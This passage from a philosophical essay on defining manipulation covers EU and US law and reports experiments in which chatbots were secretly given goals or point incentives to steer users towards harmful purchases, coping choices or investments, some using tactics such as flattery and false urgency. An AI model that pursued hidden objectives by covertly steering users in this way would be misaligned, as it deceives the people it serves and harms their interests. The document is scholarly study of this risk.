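The directive also has rules on misleading practices and on aggressive ones, which involve harassment, coercion or undue influence, and it blacklists some practices as always unfair. One is telling a consumer that the trader will lose his job or livelihood if the consumer does not buy. This guilt trip is much like the one Janice's father used, and a regulator does not have to show that it affected anyone's decision.

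Neither the general test nor the blacklist requires the consumer to have suffered a loss. A trader who lied to get someone into his shop cannot defend himself by showing that she found a bargain there. Under the directive, any loss matters if she claims compensation, but not in deciding whether the practice was unfair. The directive also allows ordinary advertising that affects how people see a product, provided it does not impair their ability to make an informed decision. An advertisement would therefore not be unlawful merely because it creates wants, which was Galbraith's complaint about advertisers.

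Article 25 of the Digital Services Act goes further in leaving out consequences. It bans online platforms from designing or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. Users do not have to decide differently, change their preferences or lose anything for the article to apply. A recital, which explains the purpose of the law, mentions undesired decisions with negative consequences for users, so harm is part of the reason for the rule but not a condition of it.

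In December 2025, the Commission fined the social network X €120 million for three breaches of the Act. One breach was under this article, because X let anyone buy its blue "verified" mark, which made it difficult for users to judge whether an account was authentic. However, the article does not apply to practices that the 2005 directive or EU data protection law already covers.

### Deception and unfairness in US law

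The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has separate tests for deceptive and unfair practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they choose or do.

The statement does mention injury, but defines it unusually. Injury exists if consumers would have chosen differently without the deception, so "injury and materiality are different names for the same concept". On this definition, a woman is injured if a false claim gets her to buy the better of two heaters. The FTC compares what she chose with what she would have chosen without the false claim, and does not need to work out which was better for her.

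The Supreme Court had taken a similar view in *Federal Trade Commission v. Algoma Lumber* (1934), a case about companies that sold western yellow pine as "California white pine". Justice Cardozo refused to weigh a saving in money against the misdescription. He wrote that "the public is entitled to get what it chooses", even if it chooses out of caprice, fashion or perhaps ignorance.

By contrast, the test for unfairness explicitly weighs benefits. Since 1994, a statute has allowed the FTC to call a practice unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Those benefits do not have to go to the people who were harmed. If a confusing payment screen costs some customers money but lets the company cut prices for everyone, the lower prices count in the company's favour.

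In 2022, the FTC accused Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, of unfairly charging players who had pressed a button by accident, for example while trying to wake the game from sleep mode. Epic agreed to pay $245 million, so no court ruled on the claim. The players had not changed their minds, and it is doubtful whether Epic manipulated them. The legal test for unfairness is therefore a poor model for a definition of manipulation, though it shows how a law can weigh benefits.

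| Rule | Must preferences change? | Must a decision change? | Must harm occur or be likely? | Can benefits offset it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | No | Yes | Yes, significant harm to the target or others | Not in the text, but the guidelines consider them when assessing harm |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, general test | No | Yes, or be likely to | No | No |
| The same directive, blacklist | No | No | No | No |
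| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | No | No | No | No |
| FTC, deception | No | It must be likely to | Only in the sense that a different choice is likely | No |
| FTC, unfairness | No | No | Yes, substantial injury | Yes, including benefits to other people |

The answer about preferences is the same in all six rows, but the answers about harm differ. The size of the penalties does not explain the difference. Fines under the AI Act's ban can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, but fines under the Digital Services Act can reach 6% without any proof of harm.

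### A model that argued for one side

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each person gave an answer on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and answered again. In the public policy experiments, people answered questions such as whether the police should use live facial recognition. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a riskier one. In the health experiments, they compared two invented supplements, such as a fast-acting sleeping tablet that leaves some people groggy and a slower, gentler one.

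About a third of the participants learned about the subject by turning over cards with short arguments or reviews. The cards favoured one side. The other participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, for at least five exchanges. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal of winning people over to one side. In about half of these conversations, they also told it to use particular manipulative tactics, and in the rest they told it not to deceive anyone or make anything up.

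The researchers then gave people a chance to act on their answers. Participants could donate part of their bonus to a campaign group, stake an extra bonus on their investment plan, or give up some of their bonus for a trial of a supplement. The groups and supplements did not exist, but people learned this only at the end. The table shows percentages calculated from the published counts. "Changed sides" refers only to people who had first leaned the other way.

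| Subject and measure | Cards | Model with hidden goal | Model with hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model had a large effect on investment decisions and a smaller one on political opinions. The differences in donations and in paying for supplements could be due to chance. Results in India differed from those in the UK and the US on most measures.

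To measure the process as well as the result, the researchers had another language model check the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt and fear. It found at least one in 30.3% of the model's replies when the researchers had told the model to use such tactics, and in 8.8% when they had not. Yet people changed sides at nearly the same rate in both groups, and they were less likely to change their minds when the model appealed to guilt or fear. Counting manipulative tactics was a poor way to predict how many people the model would influence.

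Akbulut and colleagues' definition of outcome harm requires a change that is detrimental to the target's self-interest, but their experiments measured only the change, so in practice the measure ignores benefit. The model argued for the steady fund with some people and for the risky fund with others, and nobody determined which fund was better for each person. Persuading a reckless investor to choose the steady fund therefore counted the same as persuading a pensioner to choose the risky one. The researchers call this measure a proxy for harm, partly because causing participants real harm would have been unethical. They also describe the effect as "persuasive" rather than manipulative, since honest arguments may have produced some of it.

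The results also depend on the baseline. Among people who were neutral or already leaned the right way, the cards moved 58% at least halfway towards the extreme in the health experiments, but only 17% in the finance experiments. The health cards used invented customer reviews, which may have been more convincing than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards. The model may have looked weak on health partly because it was compared with more persuasive cards.

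These experiments show little about basic preferences. The finance task asked people to maximize their profit over five years, so a new answer most likely reflects a new belief about the funds. The health task did ask which supplement people preferred, but someone might switch supplements because she now thinks grogginess is unlikely, even though she dislikes it as much as ever.

### Chatbots with a hidden incentive

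Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, built a judgement about benefit into their experiment. They randomly assigned 233 people to one of three chatbots, all based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Each person considered three imaginary situations about either purchases or emotional problems. For each situation, they rated four options on a ten-point scale, talked to the chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated the options again.

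The researchers designed one option to suit the person in the story, which they labelled optimal, and three to be harmful. For a purchase, the harmful options were a product that might not exist, one that was over budget, and one with a low price but an expensive subscription. For an emotional problem, they were withdrawing, venting and blaming oneself.

The neutral chatbot had instructions to help. The second had a hidden incentive that awarded it 100 points for steering the user to one harmful option, 50 for another and none for the optimal option. The third had the same incentive and a list of psychological tactics, such as flattery and false urgency.

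| Decision and chatbot | Shifted to a harmful option | Shifted towards the optimal option |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase, neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% |
| Purchase, hidden incentive | 61.4% | 5.3% |
| Purchase, hidden incentive and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problem, neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Emotional problem, hidden incentive | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Emotional problem, hidden incentive and tactics | 41.5% | 13.0% |

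These figures come from the detailed results. The abstract gives 35.8% instead of 28.3% for the neutral chatbot on purchases, and 62.3% instead of 61.4% for the chatbot with only a hidden incentive. The effect is large in either set of figures.

The list of tactics made no clear difference to these shifts. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to influence people, which would fit the results for Gemini. But they also told the chatbot that lacked the list to consider each user's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities, so its instructions went beyond a hidden objective.

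This experiment measured preferences more directly than the other one. With the hidden-incentive chatbot, the average rating of the product it promoted rose from 5.5 to 7.0, and the rating of the optimal product fell from 6.4 to 5.8. The ratings still measure overall preferences, and participants were rating products for a fictional shopper. A chatbot could raise a rating by playing down the cost of a subscription, without making anyone care less about money.

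The judgement about benefit is fairly reliable for purchases, because the story includes the shopper's needs and budget. It is less reliable for emotional problems, where the labels come from research on which ways of coping tend to help. Someone who vents to a friend, for example, may feel better and deal with the problem the next day. The count of harmful shifts also includes switches from one harmful option to another, and some of those switches may have been improvements.

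The study used two baselines, each person's own earlier ratings and the results of the neutral chatbot. Compared with the neutral chatbot's well-meant advice, the hidden incentive raised the rate of harmful shifts on purchases by 33 percentage points. The study had no group that decided without advice, so it cannot show how people would have fared on their own.

Of the people who discussed purchases with the hidden-incentive chatbot, 87% found it helpful. This supports Kenton and colleagues' worry that users' own reports are poor evidence of benefit.

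All the manipulative chatbots in this study tried to steer people towards something harmful. None used flattery or false urgency to sell a shopper the product that suited her. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of a harmful aim, and it offers no evidence about cases like the nurse and her patient. If a chatbot had manipulated people into the optimal choice, the researchers would have counted that as a positive shift.

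### Workable definitions and correct ones

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines manipulation without mentioning harm but concentrates on harmful cases. This is consistent, because a report can define manipulation broadly and still focus on the cases that deserve attention. The AI Act similarly describes manipulative techniques and then bans only those likely to do significant harm. Under the safety report's definition, a chatbot can manipulate someone into giving up smoking, even though the report has little reason to discuss such a case. But readers who see only harmful examples may conclude that manipulation is harmful by definition.

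The laws and experiments are good evidence about which definitions people can apply. Regulators can enforce a ban on deceptive design without measuring anyone's losses, and researchers can record changed answers without deciding who benefited. Sabour and colleagues could count harm only because they had written the options themselves and labeled the optimal one, and regulators have no such labels for choices outside an experiment.

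Definitions based on process can also be hard to apply. The language model that looked for manipulative tactics in the Gemini conversations was right on 95% of clear examples, but it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on a set chosen to include borderline cases. Experts who reviewed a small sample agreed with ordinary raters no more often than chance would predict. Leaving benefit out of a definition removes one source of disagreement, but people can still disagree about whether a remark is an appeal to guilt.

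None of this shows which definition is correct. None of the legal tests requires a change in preferences, so lawmakers can restrict manipulation without that requirement. But this doesn't establish the first stipulation, because preferences are hard to prove in court, and lawmakers would have had a reason to leave them out even if changing them were the essence of manipulation. Similarly, many countries convict drivers for having too much alcohol in their blood because the police can measure it, though being drunk doesn't consist in having a particular blood alcohol level.

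## Whether the two stipulations avoid the problem of counterfactual harm

The two stipulations are that manipulation need not change what its target wants, and that we may ignore any good it does her. If we accept both, perhaps we can say that Irving manipulated Tonya without working out how she would have fared without him, which requires a baseline and a set of values by which to judge both courses of events. The stipulations would then work like a blood alcohol limit, which spares a court from having to decide how drunk a driver was.

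### Allowing for unchanged preferences

The first stipulation counts more cases as manipulation, such as the viewer who believed in the finale, but it removes none. Beth, whose dean had her values rewritten, still counts as manipulated, and so does the user whose recommender made her value videos more and reading less. To decide whether the recommender harmed the user, we still have to choose between her old values, by which she lost 3, and her new ones, by which she gained 5.

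That choice would not arise if an influence counted as manipulation only when the target's preferences stayed fixed, because there would be only one set of values to use. But under this stricter rule, the dean would not have manipulated Beth. The rule would also favour manipulators who change their targets' preferences. A platform that lied to a user would be manipulating her only until the lies changed her tastes.

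Even if the viewer's preferences are fixed, we still have to choose a baseline for measuring harm. Suppose a rival service would have sent her the same false message if the first service had not. She would have lost 3 anyway, so a simple comparison with what would otherwise have happened implies that the first service did her no harm.

One could instead keep all the cases and require every set of values to agree. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) describe a criterion of this kind that Micah Carroll and colleagues proposed for AI systems that can change people's preferences. It accepts a way of acting only if the result is at least as good as that of inaction by every set of values considered. The recommender fails because the user lost 3 by her old values, but the music teacher also fails because his pupil was bored by music at the start. Inaction always passes, and Kanwal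 and Tran expect the criterion to recommend it often.

### Counting harms but not benefits

Someone might take "ignoring benefit" to mean that harms still count, but then an influence that helps its target on average can look worse than doing nothing. This reading sounds cautious because a manipulator could not excuse himself by pointing to the good he had done. But suppose an influence has a 90% chance of leaving its target better off by 2 and a 10% chance of leaving her worse off by 1. On average she gains 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7, but counting only the harm gives −0.1.

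It can be reasonable to give harms extra weight, as Richens and colleagues do with their measure of harm aversion, λ. In this example the expected benefit is 18 times the expected harm, so their method would favour the influence unless λ were above 17. Ignoring benefits altogether is more extreme than setting λ to any value.

It also does not remove the need for a baseline, since 2 and −1 have to be gains and losses relative to something. Suppose they describe Irving's guilt trip compared with his saying nothing. The table shows the result of comparing the same guilt trip instead with an honest conversation that would certainly have left Tonya better off by 2, or with a clumsy friend who would certainly have left her worse off by 1.

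| What would otherwise have happened | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving says nothing | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| Irving talks to her honestly | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| A clumsy friend interferes | 2.7 | 0 | 2.7 |

The expected harm varies from 0 to 0.3 although Irving does the same thing in every row. A definition that counts only harms therefore needs a baseline as much as one that counts harms and benefits, and it also gives a distorted total. The second stipulation avoids both problems because it ignores harms as well as benefits when classifying an act.

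### Leaving welfare out altogether

A definition that ignores both harm and benefit does not have to compare how good each outcome is for the target, so it does not need the utilities in the formula for harm. It may still need the probabilities, because we may still have to ask what the target would otherwise have done.

Alan Ware's 1981 definition is an example. Barnhill explains in *How philosophy might contribute to the practical ethics of online manipulation* (2022) that Ware requires the manipulator to intend to change someone's choice and succeed, without that person knowing or understanding how the manipulator affects it. To apply this to the viewer, we have to know whether she would have gone on reading without the false message. Under the EU's AI Act, it also matters whether people made a decision they would not otherwise have made.

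This causal question is easier than the question about harm, because its answer doesn't depend on whose values we use. Researchers can also test it. Suppose they send the false message to a randomly chosen half of a large group of readers, and 60% of those readers put their books down, compared with 20% of the others. If the message never causes anyone to keep reading, it made the difference for about two thirds of the recipients who stopped, though nobody can tell which ones.

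Pre-emption is still a problem. Suppose two services send a viewer the same false message, and she stops reading because of the one she opens first. Without that message she would still have stopped, because she would have opened the other. To say that the first message changed her choice, we need a broader notion of cause, like the one Beckers and colleagues use, which lets us hold fixed the fact that she never opened the second.

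A definition can avoid the causal question by covering attempts. Under Noggle's 1996 definition, which does this, the service acted manipulatively even if the viewer ignored its message. But then we have to know what the influencer was trying to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Kate Manne's example of Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives she thinks neglect her. Joan seems to be trying to make them feel guilty, though she doesn't consciously intend to.

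Software is a harder case. Suppose an algorithm tests different notifications and keeps those that bring users back, which turn out to be the ones that make users anxious. Some philosophers say such a system manipulates only in a looser sense. Michael Klenk instead defines manipulation by carelessness. On his account, a manipulator disregards whether his method reveals reasons for the target to do what the manipulator wants. This definition could cover the algorithm without assuming that it intends to mislead anyone.

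Klenk and Fleur Jongepier, the editors of *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), point out that many definitions come in two versions. For example, one version of the view that manipulation is hidden influence requires the manipulator to intend that his target not notice something important, while the other requires only that she not notice it. They add that authors do not always make clear which version they hold. The choice affects whether failed attempts and accidents count as manipulation.

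A definition could also cover any message likely to influence people, as El-Sayed and colleagues' definition does. But "likely to influence people" is still a causal claim, about readers in general instead of one reader.

### Judging how people decide

A definition that ignores outcomes has to distinguish manipulation by how it works. It could ask, as Jason Hanna does, whether the influence made the target's thinking worse, but this also requires a baseline. If a salesman slightly misleads a customer whom his rival would have misled completely, she may think better than she otherwise would have. The problem of pre-emption then applies to the quality of her thinking instead of her welfare.

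The other option is a fixed standard. El-Sayed and colleagues say that deception inherently does a great deal of process harm because it always circumvents a person's rational decision-making. A fixed standard avoids comparing the customer with how she would have been under a rival's influence. It works well for plain lies, because most people accept that a choice should not depend on a false statement, but many other cases need a more controversial standard.

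In her chapter of *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Barnhill discusses Barack Obama's 2012 presidential campaign, which compiled a database of people who might vote for him and the issues they cared about most, then used phone calls and mailings to tell them his positions on those issues. Suppose everything it told them was true. On Sunstein's view, the campaign manipulated these voters if it did not sufficiently engage their capacity for reflection. The voters did reflect, but only on a few policies, which the campaign chose because voters would like them. Barnhill adds that voters have limited attention, so this might have been the best way to help them think about Obama. To decide whether their reflection was sufficient, we need a view about how broadly informed a voter should be.

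Barnhill also discusses an advertisement that Donald Trump's political team ran before the 2018 congressional elections. It showed a caravan of Central American migrants along with video of a Mexican immigrant who had killed two police officers. On Noggle's 1996 account, its makers did not act manipulatively if they thought the fear it caused was appropriate. Barnhill notes that others may see it as a paradigm of manipulation. If we go by how much fear is actually appropriate, we have to settle part of a political argument before we can classify the advertisement.

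A standard for good thinking can also depend on an unstated judgement about what is good for people. George Akerlof and Robert Shiller's *Phishing for Phools* (2015) describes many sales practices as manipulative. In a comment discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sarah Skwire objects that they infer manipulation from choices they consider irrational, and that this shows contempt for people poorer than themselves. Whether or not she is right about the book, such an inference would rely on a judgement about benefit, which the definition was meant to exclude. If we conclude that a loan is manipulative only because we think nobody sensible would take it, we have judged what is good for the borrower.

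Definitions based on hidden influence do not need a standard for good thinking. We do not have to decide how voters should think to find out whether a voter knew that a campaign had chosen its messages for her. But these definitions leave out the many guilt trips that are not hidden.

Even so, it is often easier to judge how people should decide than how they should live. We know that the viewer should not have had to rely on a false announcement, even if we haven't decided whether television or reading is better for her.

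### Four cases

This table classifies four cases by whether the target's preferences change and whether the target ends up better or worse off. The last case is based on an example from Kanwal and Tran, in which a recommender that optimizes for immediate enjoyment promotes short, fast content and may shorten people's attention spans.

| | Better off | Worse off |
|---|---|---|
| **Preferences unchanged** | Tonya, whom a guilt trip keeps away from her abusive partner | Othello, whom Iago persuades that his wife is unfaithful |
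| **Preferences changed** | A student whose teacher goads her into a course that gives her a love of the subject | A reader whose recommender shows her short videos until she no longer wants to read books |

Suppose that each influence otherwise qualifies as manipulation, so that only preferences and welfare are in dispute. We can adopt either stipulation, both or neither, which gives four possible definitions.

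| Target | Neither: change and loss required | First only: loss required | Second only: change required | Both: neither required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tonya | No | No | No | Yes |
| Othello | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Student | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reader | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When a definition requires a loss, its answers for the student and the reader are less certain than they look, because they depend on whether we use the person's old values or her new ones. If the reader now prefers videos, she may be better off by her new values. The student may be worse off by her old values if the course took her away from something she used to enjoy more.

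The second stipulation avoids the problem, because the two definitions that ignore welfare do not require the comparison. The first stipulation determines whether Tonya and Othello can count as manipulated. But someone who wants to know whether Irving was justified, or whether the recommender's owner should compensate the reader, still has to decide how each of them fared.

### Asking what people want to want

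The reader may miss her books, or she may be relieved to have given up novels that bored her. One way to find out whether the change was acceptable is to ask about her meta-preferences, which are her preferences about her own preferences. Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that this is the only way to separate welcome changes from unwelcome or manipulative ones.

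Someone might dislike mushrooms but want to enjoy them because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that gradually interested him in mushroom dishes would change his preference in a direction he wants. He may also have preferences about how the change happens, and might be happy to learn from recipes but object to subliminal messages.

They suggest that a recommender could ask for consent before it shows something likely to change a user's preferences, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. It could also show users what it has inferred about them, so that a user could correct it if, for example, it had wrongly inferred that she loved 1970s musicals.

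An advantage of the proposal is that meta-preferences tend to be more stable than other preferences. A fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing his wish to be healthy. But Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender might set out to change a user's meta-preferences and then change her other preferences with her permission. They say no one knows how easy this would be.

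This is the problem of changing values again, now applied to her meta-preferences. We could ask what preferences she has about her meta-preferences, but the system might change those too, and few people have settled views at that level. The proposal also does little to explain why the false message about the finale was manipulative, because that message was not meant to change the viewer's tastes.

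Kanwal and Tran propose a more formal version, with five constraints on a system that influences people:

- **Inner coherence** limits conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values.
- **Reflective endorsement** limits how much she would object when she looks back.
- **Bounded influence** limits how far and how fast the system changes her preferences.
- **Epistemic integrity** requires that the system not be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences.
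- **Empowerment under uncertainty** favours keeping her options open when the system is unsure what she wants.

The constraint on bounded influence uses this measure:

Δ(t) = d(E<sub>π</sub>[θ<sub>t</sub>], E<sub>π₀</sub>[θ<sub>t</sub>])

*θ<sub>t</sub>* is the person's preferences at time *t*, and *π* is the system's policy, its rule for choosing actions. *π₀* is a baseline policy, *E* is the average over the ways events might go under each policy, and *d* is a measure of distance. The distance must stay below a limit at each step, and its total over time must stay within a budget.

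We can apply this at a single moment to the user who came to value reading at 4 and videos at 9. Without the recommender, she would have valued both at 6. If we measure distance by adding the differences, the recommender moved her by 2 + 3 = 5. If the baseline is instead a policy that would have kept her old values of 8 and 5, the distance is 4 + 4 = 8. A limit of 6 would therefore allow the influence under the first baseline but forbid it under the second.

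Averaging creates another difficulty. Suppose a system is equally likely to raise or lower the value a user puts on videos by 3. Her average preference stays the same, so the measure is zero, even though the system is certain to change her preference.

Reflective endorsement has a different weakness, because Kanwal and Tran judge the course of events by the preferences the person has at the end. A system could therefore do well on this constraint by changing her until she approved. The limit on influence restricts how much the system can change her, but depends on the baseline.

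Kanwal and Tran openly leave the choice of baseline to the designers and suggest that in education it might be a human tutor. They say that a baseline of no intervention would be inadequate for someone whose existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. They conclude that once preferences can change, designers have to make further value judgements about which changes are improvements.

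### Asking what people would endorse under better conditions

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than we ordinarily apply to people. He defines a statement as manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, roughly those in which they have the relevant information and enough time to think.

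The definition does not mention the speaker's intentions, which makes it easier to apply to a chatbot. It also gives plausible answers about the finale without requiring the viewer's preferences to change. If she had known that it was an ordinary episode, she would have endorsed reading, so the false message led her away from that choice. If the episode really was the finale, the same message led her towards the choice she would endorse.

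Tarsney's definition surprisingly implies that Irving's guilt trip is not manipulative, because it leads Tonya towards staying away from her partner, which she would probably endorse if she had good information and time to think. The teacher's remark is not manipulative either if the student would have endorsed taking the course. The definition does not mention welfare, but it exempts much of the manipulation that benefits people, because well-informed people tend to endorse what is good for them.

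That may be acceptable if the aim is to stop chatbots from leading people astray. It suits Kenton and colleagues less well, since they want to know about guilt trips even when the target benefits.

The main difficulty is deciding what the semi-ideal conditions should change. If we gave Beth every relevant fact and a month to think, she would still endorse working hard at philosophy, because the brainwashers gave her the values she would use to decide. The definition would then not count the dean's influence as manipulation. If we instead stipulated that semi-ideal conditions restore a person's old values, the music teacher's pupil would have to judge his new love of music by the tastes he had when he was bored. To restore Beth's old values and not the pupil's, we would already have to know which of them someone had manipulated.

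### Asking whether a person's own goal still matters

Another proposal comes from research on corrigibility, the property that makes an AI system accept correction or shutdown. It treats a person as having a policy that depends on her goal, and treats manipulation as overriding that policy, whether or not the result serves that goal.

The man at the fork sends a driver to Minsk and gets his dollar whichever town she wants to reach. He misdirects her if she wants Pinsk, but can tell her the truth if she wants Minsk. An honest local would send her to whichever town she named. We can see this difference without knowing whether she would have a better evening in Pinsk or supposing that anyone changed her feelings about her sister, so the test fits both stipulations.

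However, honest information can have the same effect. If the bridge on the road to Pinsk has collapsed and the man tells a driver so, she may go to Minsk whichever town she had planned to visit. To exclude this case, we have to say that an override works by exploiting how people decide, for example through biased information or emotional pressure. This condition is already most of a definition of manipulation, and it requires a standard for good decisions.

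The test also has trouble with changes in goals. Beth would now work hard whatever she had valued before, so the test counts the dean as manipulating her if we use her original goals. But it also counts a music teacher as manipulating his pupils if his lessons would win over any pupil.

Critics of the proposal make a related point about building AI systems. A designer can specify which actions override the human's policy in a simple model, but a real system could use any form of manipulation that the designer forgot to include. One critic prefers a human policy that the system cannot influence, but admits that this is hard to extend beyond a simple stop button. The reply is that the proposal was meant as a way of measuring something, not as a solution.

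### Doing without a definition

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sophie Gibert doubts that we need to define manipulation to answer important moral questions about it. She calls her position the "Reductive View" because it traces the wrong of manipulation to the infringement of other rights. In an introduction to her article on the German website Soziopolis, she says she means rights against other people's interference. People sometimes call these autonomy rights, but she says they are not rights against being prevented from acting autonomously.

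This approach can avoid comparing welfare, because infringing a person's right need not make them worse off. A stranger who breaks into a house and tidies the kitchen has still trespassed. Similarly, Gibert could say that the brainwashers infringed Beth's right against interference with her mind, however well her new life goes. She could draw on Thomas Douglas's defence of such a right in *Protecting Minds* (2026).

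The salesman who lets himself sound disappointed is a harder case, because he does not obviously infringe any right of the customer who longs for approval. Gibert could say that the salesman did nothing wrong, but many people would disagree.

Massimo Renzo has criticized Gibert's view. Renzo treats manipulation as a way of using a person. On his account, the salesman wrongs the customer by using the customer's own deliberation to sell him the car, and we don't have to find a separate right that the salesman infringed. But Renzo then has to say when someone is responding adequately to their reasons, which again requires a standard for good deliberation.

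In her 2022 chapter, Barnhill recommends a more practical way of doing without a definition. She doubts that philosophers will agree on one and thinks that insisting on one might do damage. If philosophers decided that manipulation had to be hidden, they might stop examining an advertisement that openly stirred up racist fears, just because a journalist had used the wrong word for it.

She suggests asking more specific questions instead. Is the influence hidden? Does it include false claims, or mislead people without them? Does it fail to engage people in reflection, and does the situation call for it? Are the emotions it causes appropriate, and according to whom? The questions about false claims and secrecy are mostly factual. The others require the same judgements about good thinking as a definition based on process, but make those judgements easier to see.

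The word "manipulation" is still useful to someone who has to write a rule before knowing every tactic a company might invent. A list of specific features, like a list of overrides, can leave out a new one.

Barnhill also recommends looking at effects on whole societies. For example, a campaign might win over voters by using thousands of fake accounts to make its candidate look popular, even if each voter saw only a few of the posts and hardly noticed them. To find out whether the fake accounts changed the result, we would have to know how the election would have gone without them. If the other side used fake accounts too, we would also have to decide whether to imagine the election without those.
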